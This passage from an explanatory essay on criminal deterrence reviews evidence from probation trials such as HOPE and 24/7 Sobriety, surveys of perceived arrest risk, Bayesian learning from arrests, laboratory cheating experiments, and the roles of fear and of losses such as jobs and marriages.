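A second explanation, which is easier to reconcile with the theory, is that ordinary probation in Honolulu was unusually lax. A trial measures the difference between two regimes, so where officers already respond to most violations, HOPE adds little certainty and we should expect it to add little deterrence. Comparing how often and how soon each site punished violations under ordinary probation would test this. Chance is a third possibility, but the replication covered three times as many people and four places instead of one, so it deserves more weight than the original in predicting how HOPE would work in another county.

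Despite the disagreement, the Niskanen Center was still calling for federal funding for the programme five years later. In *The Need for More Funding for HOPE SCF* (2021), it also called for longer funding for programmes that evaluators had found effective.

### South Dakota's 24/7 Sobriety

South Dakota's 24/7 Sobriety programme, which began in 2005, had a narrower aim, to stop people drinking after arrests for drink-driving and other alcohol-related offences. Participants typically take a breath test every morning and evening, and anyone who fails goes straight to jail for a day or two. Beau Kilmer and colleagues compared the state's counties before and after they adopted the programme, and estimated in 2013 that it reduced repeat arrests for drink-driving by 12 per cent and arrests for domestic violence by 9 per cent.

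The programme was not assigned at random, so counties that were getting tougher on drink-driving in other ways may have adopted it sooner. However, the staggered timing makes it less likely that a statewide trend explains the fall. The percentages refer to arrests in the whole county, including those of people who never took a test, so the effect on participants could be considerably larger.

This programme may have worked when the HOPE replication did not because it was more likely to detect violations. Two breath tests a day will catch most heavy drinking, whereas someone on HOPE could use drugs and not be selected for testing. Another possible reason is that the programme punishes drinking, which leads to the crimes it prevents. A man who stays sober for fear of tomorrow's breath test is less likely to hit his wife that night, whatever he believes about the penalty for assault. HOPE relied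 on a similar link between drugs and crime, which may be weaker. Neither explanation has been tested directly, and differences in study design could account for some of the contrast.

### What the trials say about swiftness

HOPE and 24/7 Sobriety made punishment both faster and more certain, so the evidence can't support the claim, often made by advocates, that speed contributed as much as certainty. HOPE also made each penalty lighter and added a personal warning from a judge. Even a perfect replication of the Hawaiian results would not have shown which of these changes mattered.

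In the standard model, a delay of weeks or months weakens deterrence only slightly. The offender in the earlier example multiplies a penalty by 0.8 for each year he has to wait, so three days in jail after a three-month delay seem only about 5 per cent less bad to him than three days in jail tomorrow. The delay would halve the deterrent effect only if he discounted so steeply that a year's wait shrank the penalty to a sixteenth. Some people may be that impulsive, particularly about drugs, but that is a much stronger assumption than the one that explains the weak effect of long sentences.

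Speed could matter more for its effect on certainty than in itself, as Bentham suggested. If a hearing is three months away, the court may lose track of the violation, or forgive it along with six others. A probationer who fails a test on Monday and is in a cell on Tuesday learns at once that the judge was serious. Under a slow system, he may break the rules a dozen times before anything happens and reasonably conclude that nothing will. If Bentham was right, prompt punishment deters mainly by raising the perceived risk of punishment, and a slower system might work equally well if it convinced people that punishment was coming.

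A trial could separate the effect of promptness from that of certainty by giving every violator three days in jail and randomly assigning them to start either the next day or in three months. Testing severity would need a similar design. HOPE replaced occasional long prison terms with frequent short jail stays, so equal crime rates under HOPE and ordinary probation could mean that certainty had made up for lighter penalties. For example, if ordinary probation sends one violator in 50 to prison for a year, the average is about seven days per violation, more than twice the three days that HOPE would impose every time. But at the two sites with extra revocations, HOPE did not clearly reduce total punishment, so lighter penalties are a less convincing explanation for its lack of benefit there.

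## Surveys and laboratory experiments on perceived risk

A threat of punishment can deter people only through what they believe about it. A burglar who doesn't know that the police have hired more detectives, or that sentences have become longer, has no reason to change his plans. Few offenders are warned as clearly as the probationers in Hawaii's HOPE programme.

*How much do we really know about criminal deterrence?* (Paternoster, 2010) sets out the chain of causes that deterrence depends on. The state changes the actual chance or severity of punishment, people revise their beliefs about it, and the new beliefs change how much crime they commit. Most studies of police and prisons measure only the first and last steps, and Nagin complained in 1998 that they treat the middle as a "black box". He was convinced that people who think punishment is likely commit less crime, but he pointed out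 that this does not prove that a government can deter crime, because the government must also be able to change what people think.

Suppose everyone believes that half of all burglars get caught, and goes on believing it whatever the police do. The threat of arrest may then prevent a great deal of burglary, so its absolute effect is large. But hiring more detectives will deter nobody, so the incremental effect is zero. (The detectives might still reduce burglary through incapacitation.)

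### How accurate are people's estimates?

People tend to overestimate the risk of arrest, often by a lot. Lochner (2003), in *Individual Perceptions of the Criminal Justice System*, used a national survey that asked young Americans for the percentage chance that they would be arrested if they stole a car. The average answer was 64 per cent among white boys, 54 per cent among Hispanic boys and 52 per cent among black boys. The police made an arrest for about 10 per cent of car thefts, after allowing for thefts that victims never reported. Even boys who had recently stolen a car put the chance at 40 to 50 per cent.

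Some of this gap may come from how the boys interpreted the question. A boy may have given the chance that a car thief is arrested sooner or later, which is much higher than the chance for a single theft. Or he may have imagined stealing a typical car, when in practice he would steal only one that looked easy. The official rate also describes only people who choose to steal. If clumsy boys don't steal because they know they would be caught, their high estimates could be correct without affecting that rate. It is unclear how much of the gap these possibilities explain, but they would have to explain a lot of it for the boys' answers to be accurate.

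People do have some knowledge of their chances of being punished. In another survey that Lochner used, the crimes for which young men thought arrest was more likely were also those with higher official arrest rates. Hjalmarsson found that teenagers expect a greater chance of jail once they are old enough for adult court.

Overestimation of the risk of being caught helps governments by deterring people without the expense of catching them. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, a review of research on perceived risk, notes that legal systems rely heavily on it. But it can be hard to sustain. When the police publicise a crackdown on drunk driving, offending usually falls at first, then rises again as drivers discover that the risk is still low. Lawrence Sherman called this loss of effect "initial deterrence decay", and Nagin reports that it typically begins while the crackdown is still under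 way.

### Do beliefs follow actual punishment?

If people noticed changes in the risk of punishment, it would not matter much for policy that they misjudged its level. Suppose everyone overestimated the arrest rate by 40 percentage points. A county that raised the rate from 10 to 20 per cent would still raise its residents' estimate from 50 to 60 per cent. We can check whether people notice such differences by comparing places, to see if people where there is more punishment believe there is more of it.

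Kleck, Sever and colleagues (2005), in *Missing Link in General Deterrence Research*, telephoned 1,500 residents of 54 large urban counties in the United States. They asked how certain, severe and swift punishment was in the respondent's own county for homicide, robbery, aggravated assault and burglary, and compared the answers with official figures for the previous ten years. Using five measures of punishment for each crime, they made 20 estimates of the effect of actual punishment on perceived punishment. Two were positive and statistically significant, one was negative and significant, and 17 were not statistically significant.

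If there were no relationship, we would expect about one of 20 such tests to look significant by chance, so three significant results are weak evidence, particularly when they differ in direction. The finding covers the severity and swiftness of punishment as well as its certainty. People in counties with long sentences did not consistently believe that sentences there were long.

Lochner found a similar pattern among boys. Where a county's arrest rate for car theft was 10 percentage points higher, boys' estimates of their own risk were only 1.3 points higher. About half of that difference disappeared when he controlled for age and race, and the rest was undetectable when he also controlled for living in a metropolitan area. Even with family background and test scores added, all these factors together explained no more than 3 per cent of the variation in what boys believed.

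He also tested the "broken windows" theory of James Q. Wilson and George Kelling, which holds that neglected neighbourhoods encourage crime because they make people think nobody will interfere. Young men in neighbourhoods with crime and disrepair did not think arrest was less likely than other young men did. Victims of crime did not lower their estimates of the chance of arrest either, although most had presumably seen an offender get away with it.

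These comparisons between people in different places have limits. Official arrest rates contain errors, which would hide a weak relationship. Kleck and colleagues asked the general public about average punishment in a whole county over a decade, which most people have no reason to know, especially if they have never considered committing a crime. We would expect offenders to know more, but according to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's summary of the study, criminals and non-criminals did not differ in their perceptions of risk. That weakens the objection, although a telephone survey of ordinary households is unlikely to reach many active robbers.

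### How an arrest changes an estimate

People may learn the risk of arrest from their own experience if they don't learn it from official arrest rates or the state of their streets. Economists and criminologists often describe this learning with Bayes' rule, which specifies how much to revise an estimate given new evidence.

Suppose a young man's belief about the risk of arrest for theft is as firm as if he had watched n thefts and seen a of them end in arrest. His estimate is a/n. He then commits a theft himself, and counts it along with the others:

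new estimate if arrested = (a + 1) / (n + 1)

new estimate if not arrested = a / (n + 1)

The table compares a newcomer, whose belief rests on the equivalent of ten thefts, with a veteran, whose belief rests on 100.

| | Estimate before the theft | After an arrest | After getting away with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer (3 arrests in 10 thefts) | 30.0% | 36.4% | 27.3% |
| Veteran (30 arrests in 100 thefts) | 30.0% | 30.7% | 29.7% |

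An arrest raises a newcomer's estimate of the risk of being caught a good deal, but barely changes a veteran's. The estimate also falls whenever a theft goes unpunished, as most do, so where police rarely catch anyone, offenders learn that they had overestimated the risk. Suppose newcomers start with an estimate of 30 per cent and the true risk is 10 per cent. After a single theft, nine in ten will lower their estimate to 27.3 per cent and one will raise it to 36.4 per cent, which brings the average down to 28.2 per cent.

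In *Testing a Bayesian learning theory of deterrence among serious juvenile offenders*, Anwar and Loughran (2011) checked whether real offenders learn in this way. They used the Pathways to Desistance study, which followed 1,354 young people from Philadelphia and Phoenix for seven years after a court found them guilty of a serious offence, usually a felony. Their average age at the start was 16. Interviewers asked them every six months for three years, and then once a year, what crimes they had committed and how likely they thought they were to be caught.

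Anwar and Loughran estimated that someone who commits one crime and is arrested for it will rate his risk of being caught 6.3 per cent higher than if he had got away with it. If we read that as percentage points, it is the change the model would give for someone whose belief rests on about 15 observed crimes, which is somewhat firmer than the newcomer's. The effect was smaller for more experienced offenders, as the model predicts.

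In *Studying Deterrence Among High-Risk Adolescents*, a bulletin for the US Department of Justice, Loughran, Brame and colleagues (2015) describe the effect of an arrest on perceived risk as slight, at about 5 per cent. They explain that the model uses the number of arrests divided by the number of crimes, so one arrest after ten crimes moves the estimate only about a tenth as much as one arrest after a single crime. The young people who commit the most crime learn the least from an arrest, because their beliefs are already firm and they have committed so many crimes without being arrested. If arrests deter by changing beliefs, they probably do so mostly at the start of a criminal career.

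Nagin asked in 1998 whether an arrest for one crime makes other crimes seem riskier, because the answer affects the value of targeted policing. If robbers who fear a crackdown on robbery switch to burglary, the crackdown achieves less than it seems to. Anwar and Loughran found that an arrest for an aggressive crime such as assault also raised the perceived risk of crimes committed for money, though perhaps by slightly less. The bulletin, which shares an author with that study, reports instead that an arrest appears to affect perceptions of only that type of crime. On that basis it recommends policies aimed at particular offences, which the original result only partly supports.

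Lochner found the same kind of learning in the general population. Young men who had stolen something worth more than $50 or sold drugs without being arrested lowered their estimates of the chance of arrest by the next interview, while those arrested for theft raised theirs. A brother's crimes also tended to lower a boy's estimate, but a brother's arrest had no clear effect. Lochner found no sign of the "gambler's fallacy", in which someone who has just been arrested thinks he has used up his bad luck and is now safer.

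Lochner could not show that an arrest has a lasting effect on perceived risk. In a simple comparison, about 30 per cent of a boy's estimate of the risk carried over from one year to the next, but this fell below 4 per cent after Lochner allowed for permanent differences between individuals. If an arrest raises someone's estimate by 10 percentage points, 3 points would remain a year later at the higher figure, and less than half a point at the lower one. Some of this apparent change is probably measurement error, since people who pick a rough number each time will seem to change their minds when they haven't.

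### Why offenders may be optimists

Learning from experience can leave active offenders underestimating the risk of arrest, even if their first estimate was correct. Suppose 100 newcomers correctly put the risk at 30 per cent, and each will steal as long as he thinks it is below 31 per cent. All of them steal once, and the police arrest 30. Those 30 raise their estimate to 36.4 per cent and stop stealing, while the other 70 lower theirs to 27.3 per cent and continue.

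A survey of these men would show that thieves underestimate the risk of arrest and that men who have stopped stealing overestimate it, although they all began with the same accurate belief. Lochner points out that two otherwise identical people can therefore end up behaving differently by chance, because the one who happens to escape arrest early on is more likely to keep stealing.

The same process delays the effect of policy. If people learn only from their own arrests, doubling the arrest rate deters nobody at first, and crime falls later as more offenders are arrested and learn of the higher risk. Lochner's model also implies that a temporary increase in arrests would keep reducing crime after it ended, because the people arrested would remember being arrested. That depends on their remembering it for a long time, which his estimates do not establish.

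### Do these surveys undermine the police studies?

Kleck (2016), in *Objective Risks and Individual Perceptions of Those Risks*, thinks the survey results are devastating for most research on deterrence. By his count, more than 80 per cent of the deterrence research in economics journals compares whole places or periods. Such studies rely on the assumption that actual punishment is a good guide to perceived punishment, and if it isn't, he argues, they show little about deterrence.

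Pickett and Roche (2016), in *Arrested Development*, make a similar case against a theory of policing that Nagin, Robert Solow and Cynthia Lum had proposed the year before. They cite several studies that found no link between actual and perceived risk, including Lochner's and two by Kleck and J. C. Barnes. Kleck and Barnes found that people in counties with more police per head did not think arrest more likely. Pickett and Roche complain that reviews by Robert Apel and Nagin dismissed these findings on questionable methodological grounds. They want researchers to find out where beliefs about punishment come from before telling the police how to operate.

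According to *Reassessing the missing link in general deterrence research*, those on the other side of the dispute regard the mismatch between actual and perceived punishment as misleading and uninformative about deterrence. The article applies to this dispute an idea from behavioural economics called coherent arbitrariness, which holds that someone's starting estimate may be almost random even though his responses to changes are sensible. One boy may guess for no good reason that car thieves have a 40 per cent chance of arrest, and another may guess 80 per cent, yet both may raise their guesses when a policeman appears at the corner. Comparing such guesses across counties would show mostly noise.

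Lochner's results are consistent with this. He could explain almost none of the differences between boys' beliefs, but those beliefs changed in the expected direction when the boys committed crimes or were arrested. So the surveys show only that beliefs don't reflect the average level of punishment in a county, not that beliefs are fixed.

That distinction matters for the police studies because the effect in most of them did not depend on offenders knowing an average arrest rate. In Buenos Aires, police stood outside particular buildings day and night, so a car thief could have seen the guard even if he was wrong about the arrest rate for car theft in Argentina. Crime in Washington and London also fell within days or weeks of the extra deployments, too soon for offenders to have learned about them from their own arrests. Something visible must have deterred them, whether they feared arrest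 or only expected the officer to stop them. A telephone survey about the county as a whole would not detect this effect.

Kleck's criticism also mostly does not apply to the studies of Denmark's DNA database, the Italian pardon and HOPE, because the people in them had received a personal warning. That probably helps explain why several of the largest effects in this literature come from such people.

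Kleck's finding is stronger evidence against the idea that a government can deter crime by quietly improving its arrest rate. If a city trains better detectives and solves 15 per cent of its burglaries instead of 10, most burglars may never realise that their risk has risen, though those who get caught will learn a little. The finding also makes deterrence a weaker explanation for Chalfin and McCrary's results for American cities, where police forces grew over many years without any dramatic change on the streets.

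The problem is at least as serious for severity. Anyone in the street can see a patrol car, but the difference between a sentence of eight years and one of ten is hard to notice until a judge hands it down. When a longer maximum sentence has no measurable effect, as with drink-driving in Finland, we can't tell whether people knew about it and didn't care or never found out. If they never found out, the result is poor evidence of whether severity would deter people who understood the law.

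### Do people who fear arrest commit less crime?

Many studies examine the link from belief to behaviour by asking people how likely they think punishment is and how much crime they have committed or intend to commit. Nagin concluded in 1998 that, with few exceptions, people who think punishment more likely or its consequences worse report less crime. Tyler writes in a review that perceived certainty matters most, swiftness next and severity least.

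The relationships are weak, however. Tyler cites a study of drug laws by Robert MacCoun in which differences in perceived risk explained about 5 per cent of the variation in drug use, equivalent to a correlation of roughly −0.2. *The Empirical Status of Deterrence Theory* (2006), a meta-analysis by Travis Pratt and colleagues, found at most modest effects for perceived certainty and weaker ones for severity. The effect of certainty shrank, often to almost nothing, in studies that controlled for other causes of crime. Simple correlations may therefore overstate the effect, because someone with law-abiding friends may both commit less crime and think that criminals get caught.

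Dolling, Entorf and colleagues (2009), in *Is Deterrence Effective?*, reviewed 700 studies of deterrence and found that the results depended partly on the researchers' methods. Surveys that ask about past crimes and present beliefs can make it hard to tell cause from effect. The 70 successful thieves above think the risk is lower because they have stolen and got away with it. If we surveyed them this way, we would find that low perceived risk goes with more theft, and might wrongly conclude that it led them to steal. Lochner avoided this problem by comparing boys' beliefs at one interview with the crimes they reported at a later one. Boys who thought arrest less likely went on to commit more crime.

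Errors in measuring beliefs, by contrast, make deterrence look weaker. Boys' answers clustered at round figures such as 50, 75 and 100 per cent, and the correlation between one year's answer and the next was only 0.32. If the answers only roughly reflect what the boys really think, the true effect of perceived risk must be stronger than the raw figures suggest. Lochner found strong deterrent effects when he built a model that allowed for these errors. His result depends on his assumptions about the errors, but the weak correlations in other surveys may well be too low for the same reason.

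The effect of an increase in perceived risk may also depend on how high that risk already seems. Loughran and colleagues report that among the young offenders in the Pathways study, differences in perceived risk below about 30 per cent had no association with offending. Between 30 and 90 per cent, the likelihood of offending fell steadily as perceived risk rose, and above 90 per cent it fell faster. If this pattern is causal, persuading someone that his risk has risen from 50 to 60 per cent will make him less likely to offend, but persuading him that it has risen from 10 to 20 per cent will not. Tyler sees such a threshold as a reason to concentrate police on a few places or people, where they can raise the risk enough to deter offending, instead of spreading them thinly.

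The actual chance of arrest for most thefts is well below 30 per cent, so a threshold at 30 per cent would mean that overestimating the risk is the main thing that keeps people from stealing, and that accurate information could lead to more theft. But the young people who gave very low estimates may have been hard to deter for other reasons. Many were probably frequent offenders who had often escaped arrest and expected large rewards from crime. Nobody has tested what would happen if their estimates went up.

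Loughran and colleagues also suggest that vagueness about the risk deters people. Their argument starts from gambling, where most people prefer a known 50 per cent chance of winning to a chance that could be anything from zero to 100 per cent. A burglar with the same dislike of the unknown might be more wary of unpredictable patrols than of regular ones, even if both would catch him equally often. In the Pathways study, perceived risk deterred crimes committed for money more strongly among people who were less certain of their risk estimates, provided that those estimates were low.

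The bulletin recommends random patrols on this basis, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. The researchers never varied anyone's uncertainty, and they measured it by how much a person's estimates differed from one crime to another. A boy who is sure that shoplifting carries a 10 per cent risk and robbery a 60 per cent risk would score as uncertain. The Minneapolis patrols, which came and went unpredictably, are better evidence that such a policy can work, but that trial had no comparison group with predictable patrols.

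According to the same bulletin, serious young offenders respond to the certainty of punishment but not to its severity. Before any adjustment, those whom the courts sent to an institution averaged 1.2 new arrests a year, against 0.63 for those on probation. When the researchers compared young people with similar backgrounds, the difference almost disappeared, and longer stays did not reduce reoffending either. This is useful evidence on specific deterrence and agrees with the wider research on prison and reoffending.

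This evidence doesn't establish whether certainty or severity deters more, because the test of severity was based on what happened after people had been punished, while the test of certainty was based on what they believed would happen next time. A fair comparison would use beliefs for both. Jeffrey Fagan and Alex Piquero measured both beliefs in one study and found that offending tended to be lower over time when young people understood how severe punishment would be as well as how likely it was.

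### Experiments with cheating and fines

Surveys measure the beliefs people already have about punishment. In a laboratory, an experimenter can tell participants the chance of getting caught and the penalty, vary each separately, and see who breaks the rules. This removes most of the uncertainty about what people know, and random assignment removes the confounding effect of having law-abiding friends. Under these conditions, certainty outranks severity less consistently.

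Michael Block and Vernon Gerety (1995) compared students with prison inmates in experiments where participants could make money by breaking a rule, at the risk of a fine. The students responded more to the size of the fine, and the prisoners more to the chance of having to pay it. Becker's model would explain this if students dislike risk and prisoners like it, so the experiments give his claim about offenders some of the independent support it lacked. But prisoners are offenders who got caught, and they may be more reckless than those who didn't.

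Nagin and Greg Pogarsky (2003) gave people a trivia quiz with a cash bonus for doing well and a chance to cheat. Fewer cheated when detection was more likely, but a harsher penalty made no clear difference. In Lana Friesen's (2012) experiment on obeying regulations, however, making the penalty more severe deterred more violations than an equivalent increase in the probability of punishment.

Two increases are equivalent in this sense if they raise the expected fine by the same amount. Becker's model therefore predicts Friesen's result for people who are risk-averse, as most are in most situations.

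The experimental result doesn't contradict the evidence on prison sentences. Two of the main reasons for expecting certainty to matter more than severity are that people discount delayed punishment and that an arrest is harmful in itself. Neither applies in the experiment, because a laboratory fine is due the same afternoon and a participant who breaks a rule in a game normally loses only the fine.

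Shame might also explain why Nagin and Pogarsky's result was different. Getting caught cheating in a quiz is embarrassing even if the penalty is small, so a higher chance of detection increases the risk of embarrassment in a way that a larger penalty doesn't. In a game about regulations, a fine may feel more like an ordinary business expense. This is only a guess, since the experiments also differed in other ways. Researchers could test it by running two versions of the same game and describing the violation as cheating in only one.

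The small sums are another reason for caution. Losing £20 barely changes a student's lifetime wealth, so on Becker's account he should be nearly risk-neutral, and the chance and size of the fine should matter about equally to him. If the size matters much more, he is probably reacting to the loss itself rather than to its effect on his wealth. We can't assume that he would weigh five years in prison the same way, and it would be unethical to test this by experiment.

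Student samples raise a different problem. Most students would not commit a burglary at any realistic level of punishment, so changes in policy make little difference to them. Block and Gerety's prisoners were closer to the people the law is trying to deter, and their answer was the opposite of the students'.

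## What makes a threat work on a person: fear, future stakes and the later self

In Block and Gerety's experiment, students and prisoners faced similar fines but reacted differently, so a threat's effect depends on the person threatened as well as on its certainty and severity. Becker's model partly allows for this, since people can differ in what they gain from a crime, what they lose if punished and how they feel about risk. But it assumes that everyone weighs these things before acting, and people who commit crimes often don't seem to. Cases where threats fail help show what a threat needs to work.

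### Crimes that nobody thinks through

Pogarsky, Roche and Pickett (2018), in *Offender Decision-Making in Criminology*, reviewed what behavioural economics can add to Becker's account. They quote the criminologists Michael Gottfredson and Travis Hirschi, who described the vast majority of crimes as trivial, mundane acts that take little preparation and often fail to produce what the offender wanted. Such acts fit the fast, automatic thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1, whereas Becker's offender uses the slow, deliberate thinking of System 2.

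Jean-Louis van Gelder and Reinout de Vries make a similar distinction between "hot" decisions, driven by feelings such as anger, and "cool" ones, in which people consider risks and consequences. In their experiments, participants who first unscrambled words like "mood" and "feeling" relied more on emotion when they answered questions about committing a crime. Participants whom the researchers had put in a cool frame of mind relied more on their estimates of the risk. If real offenders behave the same way, the threat of arrest could deter a man in the afternoon but not during an argument that night, even if his estimate of the risk stayed the same. But all of these experiments used hypothetical crimes, and unscrambling a few words has a much milder effect than real anger.

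Tyler concludes that deterrence works for crimes with an economic motive, such as burglary, but not for crimes committed in the heat of the moment. Tyler also concludes that alcohol and drugs help determine whether emotional violence occurs. Consistent with the first conclusion, the meta-analysis by Pratt and colleagues found the largest effects of perceived punishment for white-collar crime, which usually leaves time to think.

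A drunk man may know the penalty for assault as well as he did when sober and still not think of it. But the threat of punishment can deter him earlier, while he is deciding whether to drink, as in South Dakota's 24/7 Sobriety programme. This is harder to do with anger, because few people can predict an argument as reliably as a drinker can predict getting drunk.

Quick decisions can still take account of risk. According to Pogarsky and colleagues, burglars rely on rules of thumb based on cues such as lighting and how conspicuous a house is, partly because lingering to gather more information would itself be risky. A burglar who skips a well-lit house is responding to the chance of being caught without calculating it. A visible patrol gives him such a cue, but a longer prison sentence doesn't.

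Deterrence can work even though some offenders never consider being caught, because it affects who becomes an offender. Imagine 1,000 people tempted to steal. The thought of arrest stops 900 of them, while the other 100 never think about it and steal. Anyone who interviewed the thieves would find that none had considered arrest, although the threat had prevented 90 per cent of the thefts. The interviews would still be useful, because they would show that a harsher penalty would have no effect on these 100.

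Careless people may also respond to threats when the threats are clear enough. In a national survey of American adolescents, Raymond Paternoster and Greg Pogarsky found less delinquency, drug use and heavy drinking among those who made decisions more thoughtfully. David Maimon and colleagues later found that thoughtfulness made the most difference to violence and intoxication at school when the school's sanctions were lenient. This may be because strict schools restrain careless pupils too, which narrows the gap between them and thoughtful pupils. But strict and lenient schools probably differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

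### How people feel about losses

Even people who do think about punishment may not weigh it as Becker assumed. In prospect theory, which Kahneman developed with Amos Tversky, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each extra pound of loss hurts less than the one before. A £2,000 fine feels less than twice as bad as a £1,000 fine. People will therefore gamble to avoid a loss even if they are cautious about gains. This offers a reason for Becker's claim that offenders are risk-seeking, since the theory implies that most people are when they face a penalty.

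Pogarsky and colleagues suggest that this declining sensitivity may help explain why severity deters less than certainty. But under prospect theory, people also give too much weight to small probabilities, which can have the opposite effect. Suppose someone treats a 10 per cent chance of a fine as if it were 17 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance as if it were 26 per cent. Doubling the chance then increases its weight by only about 50 per cent. If a doubled fine feels 1.6 times as bad, doubling the fine will deter him slightly more than doubling the chance. So for crimes that the police rarely solve, prospect theory does not clearly predict that certainty deters more than severity.

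The effect of a sentence also depends on what the person expected. In Maryland, judges can depart from recommended sentences, and the state periodically revises its recommendations to match the sentences judges give. Shawn Bushway and Emily Owens used these revisions to compare people who received similar sentences after facing different recommended ones. The further the actual sentence fell below the recommended one, the more people reoffended. Bushway and Owens explain this as a matter of relief, since four years in prison seems lenient to a man who expected eight. He may also have learned that the courts don't carry out their threats. Either way, when a state threatens much more punishment than it imposes, the punishment it does impose deters less.

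A less convincing application is to people who resist arrest, even though resisting rarely succeeds and can have serious consequences. Whichard and Felson argued that a suspect who sees arrest coming already counts it as a loss, and so takes a wild gamble to avoid it. In a 2004 survey of American inmates, those who had been on probation or parole, or had been carrying something illegal, were more likely to have resisted. But these people also had more to lose from being arrested, so Becker's model would predict the same behaviour. Beccaria expected it too.

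### Do serious offenders respond to incentives?

Offenders may still weigh costs and benefits. Loughran, Wilson and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Can Rational Choice Be Considered a General Theory of Crime?*, using the same Pathways data on serious young offenders as Anwar and Loughran. Most people would expect these adolescents, who came from poorer families and committed violent and drug crimes as well as property crimes, to be less rational than average. Loughran and colleagues complained that earlier tests of rational choice theory had measured the costs of crime in detail but largely ignored its rewards, so they included both. They followed each person over time, which removed the effect of fixed differences between people.

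As the young people's views of the costs and benefits changed, their offending changed in the way the theory predicts, and the result held across subgroups. This is hard to reconcile with Tyler's view that deterrence does not work for expressive crimes, but the conflict is smaller than it looks, because incentives can have a general influence on crime while legal threats have a small one. A boy who gives up fighting because it no longer impresses his friends, for example, is responding to an incentive that did not come from the law. In the Pathways data, severity did not appear to deter these young people, and differences in the perceived risk of arrest mattered only above about 30 per cent.

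The result also doesn't show that the young people calculated. Someone who just feels more afraid when arrest seems more likely would show the same pattern, and so would someone using a good rule of thumb. To find out how a threat affects a person internally, researchers have to measure more than beliefs and behaviour.

### Fear

Believing that something is dangerous is different from being afraid of it. A nervous passenger can know that flying is safer than driving and still dread take-off. In *Toward a bifurcated theory of emotional deterrence*, Pickett, Roche and Pogarsky (2018) treat perceived risk as a judgement, and fear of being caught as a feeling of anxiety or dread. They argue that criminologists have mostly overlooked this difference.

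Experiments in a 2016 survey of 965 adults from across the country tested the distinction between perceived risk and fear. The two were separate, although people who thought they were more likely to be caught also tended to be more afraid. Perceived risk reduced people's willingness to offend partly through fear. Fear was also a better predictor than self-control or past offending of whether people said they would commit a particular crime.

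When the perceived risk of arrest deters a person through fear, the risk frightens him and the fear makes him less likely to offend. Suppose that a rise of 10 percentage points in the perceived chance of arrest adds 5 points to his fear, and that each point of fear lowers his chance of offending by 0.4 percentage points. The rise in perceived risk then lowers his chance of offending by 2 percentage points. If arrest doesn't frighten him, this effect is zero, however accurately he estimates the risk. He may still decide on reflection that the crime isn't worth it, but that is a different process, and it needs time and a clear head.

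A follow-up survey of 829 young adults examined what comes before fear. Roche, Wilson and Pickett (2020), in *Perceived Control, Severity, Certainty, and Emotional Fear*, found that people who felt they could control whether they got caught thought capture was less likely. A burglar who considers himself careful may hear that the police are solving more burglaries and assume they are catching other burglars.

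Both surveys share the weakness that people were safely filling in a questionnaire when they answered questions about crimes they might commit. Someone who would never drive drunk may say that the idea frightens him and that he wouldn't do it, even if fear isn't what stops him.

Yu Gao, Adrian Raine and colleagues avoided this problem in 2010 by using criminal records. They had data on 1,795 children from Mauritius whose fear conditioning had been tested at age three. In this kind of test, a child hears one tone that comes before an unpleasant noise and another that doesn't. A child who has learned the connection sweats slightly more at the first tone, and electrodes on the skin detect this. Twenty years later, 137 of them had criminal records. Gao and colleagues compared these offenders with 274 others matched for sex, ethnic background and social adversity. The offenders had shown weaker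 fear conditioning at age three than the comparison group.

The test came long before the crimes, so a criminal lifestyle can't have caused the weak response. But the study doesn't show that these people committed crimes because they didn't fear arrest. A child who doesn't connect a warning with what follows may also learn less from his parents' punishments, and grow up with fewer scruples as well as less fear of the police. Weak responses to the tone could also reflect poor attention. And an average difference between two groups doesn't help much in predicting what any one child will do.

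Fear also has to be present when the person makes the choice. "Scared straight" programmes take teenagers to meet hardened prisoners to put them off crime. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is juvenile delinquency a failure of imagination?* suggests that these programmes probably fail because the emotion wears off. A prison visit in March does little to deter a boy whose friends want to steal a car in September, but a police car on the corner that night could frighten him when he is deciding. This qualifies the distinction between hot and cool decisions, because fear is itself a hot emotion. Someone too excited to weigh the consequences may still be frightened, unless his anger is stronger.

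### Something to lose

People often fear losing a job or a marriage rather than the sentence itself. Nagin offers this as one explanation for why certainty deters better than severity.

Williams and Hawkins, who introduced the term "fear of arrest" in 1986, divided the costs of arrest into three kinds. Arrest brings stigma, and it can damage relationships and ruin plans in which a person has invested, such as a career. Some earlier researchers had treated social disapproval as separate from deterrence, but Williams and Hawkins counted these costs as part of deterrence if they depend on the arrest. For example, a man might not hit his wife because his brother would despise him for it. The law is deterring him if his brother would find out only through an arrest, but not if his brother would despise him whether or not the police came.

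The informal consequences of arrest, such as losing a job, vary much more from person to person than the legal sentence does. Suppose anyone who is arrested loses 2 units from the night in a cell, and a man with a good job loses another 20 if his employer finds out and dismisses him. With a 10 per cent chance of arrest, the expected loss from committing the crime is 2.2 units for him and 0.2 for someone without a job. Doubling the chance of arrest doubles both figures, so the same police work adds eleven times as much to the expected loss of the man with the job.

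Lawrence Sherman and Douglas Smith reported in 1992 that arrest reduced later violence among men who had jobs and increased it among men who did not. They studied minor domestic violence cases in Milwaukee, where the police had agreed to decide by lot whether to arrest suspects or only warn them. Because the choice was random, arrest probably caused these changes. We can be less sure that employment caused the difference between the two groups, since jobs were not assigned at random and employed men may also have drunk less or had steadier relationships.

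The result for unemployed men is hard to explain with a theory based only on what a person stands to lose. A man with little to lose should respond weakly to an arrest, but he shouldn't become more violent. Perhaps the arrest made him angry, and without a job to lose, he had less reason to restrain himself. The study is about specific deterrence, so it doesn't show how the prospect of arrest affects unemployed men who have never been arrested.

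Most tax evaders have something to lose. Steven Klepper and Nagin asked taxpayers how likely they thought the tax authority was to detect evasion and how likely it was to prosecute if it did. They called the second probability "severity", though it is a later stage of certainty. Any chance of prosecution above zero was a strong deterrent, but a higher chance deterred no more than a low one. Pogarsky and colleagues cite this as an example of declining sensitivity to losses. Respectable taxpayers may also be unwilling to risk the disgrace of a criminal prosecution, however unlikely it is. They would then differ from the young offenders in the Pathways study, for whom small risks made no difference.

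Punishment can also weaken later threats by taking away what a person fears losing. If an employer dismisses a man after his first arrest, the threat of losing that job can't deter him from a second crime. He can also lose his home and family during a long prison term. This may help explain prison's poor record in preventing reoffending. A state that relies on fear of arrest therefore has a reason to limit the lasting damage punishment does.

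### The later self

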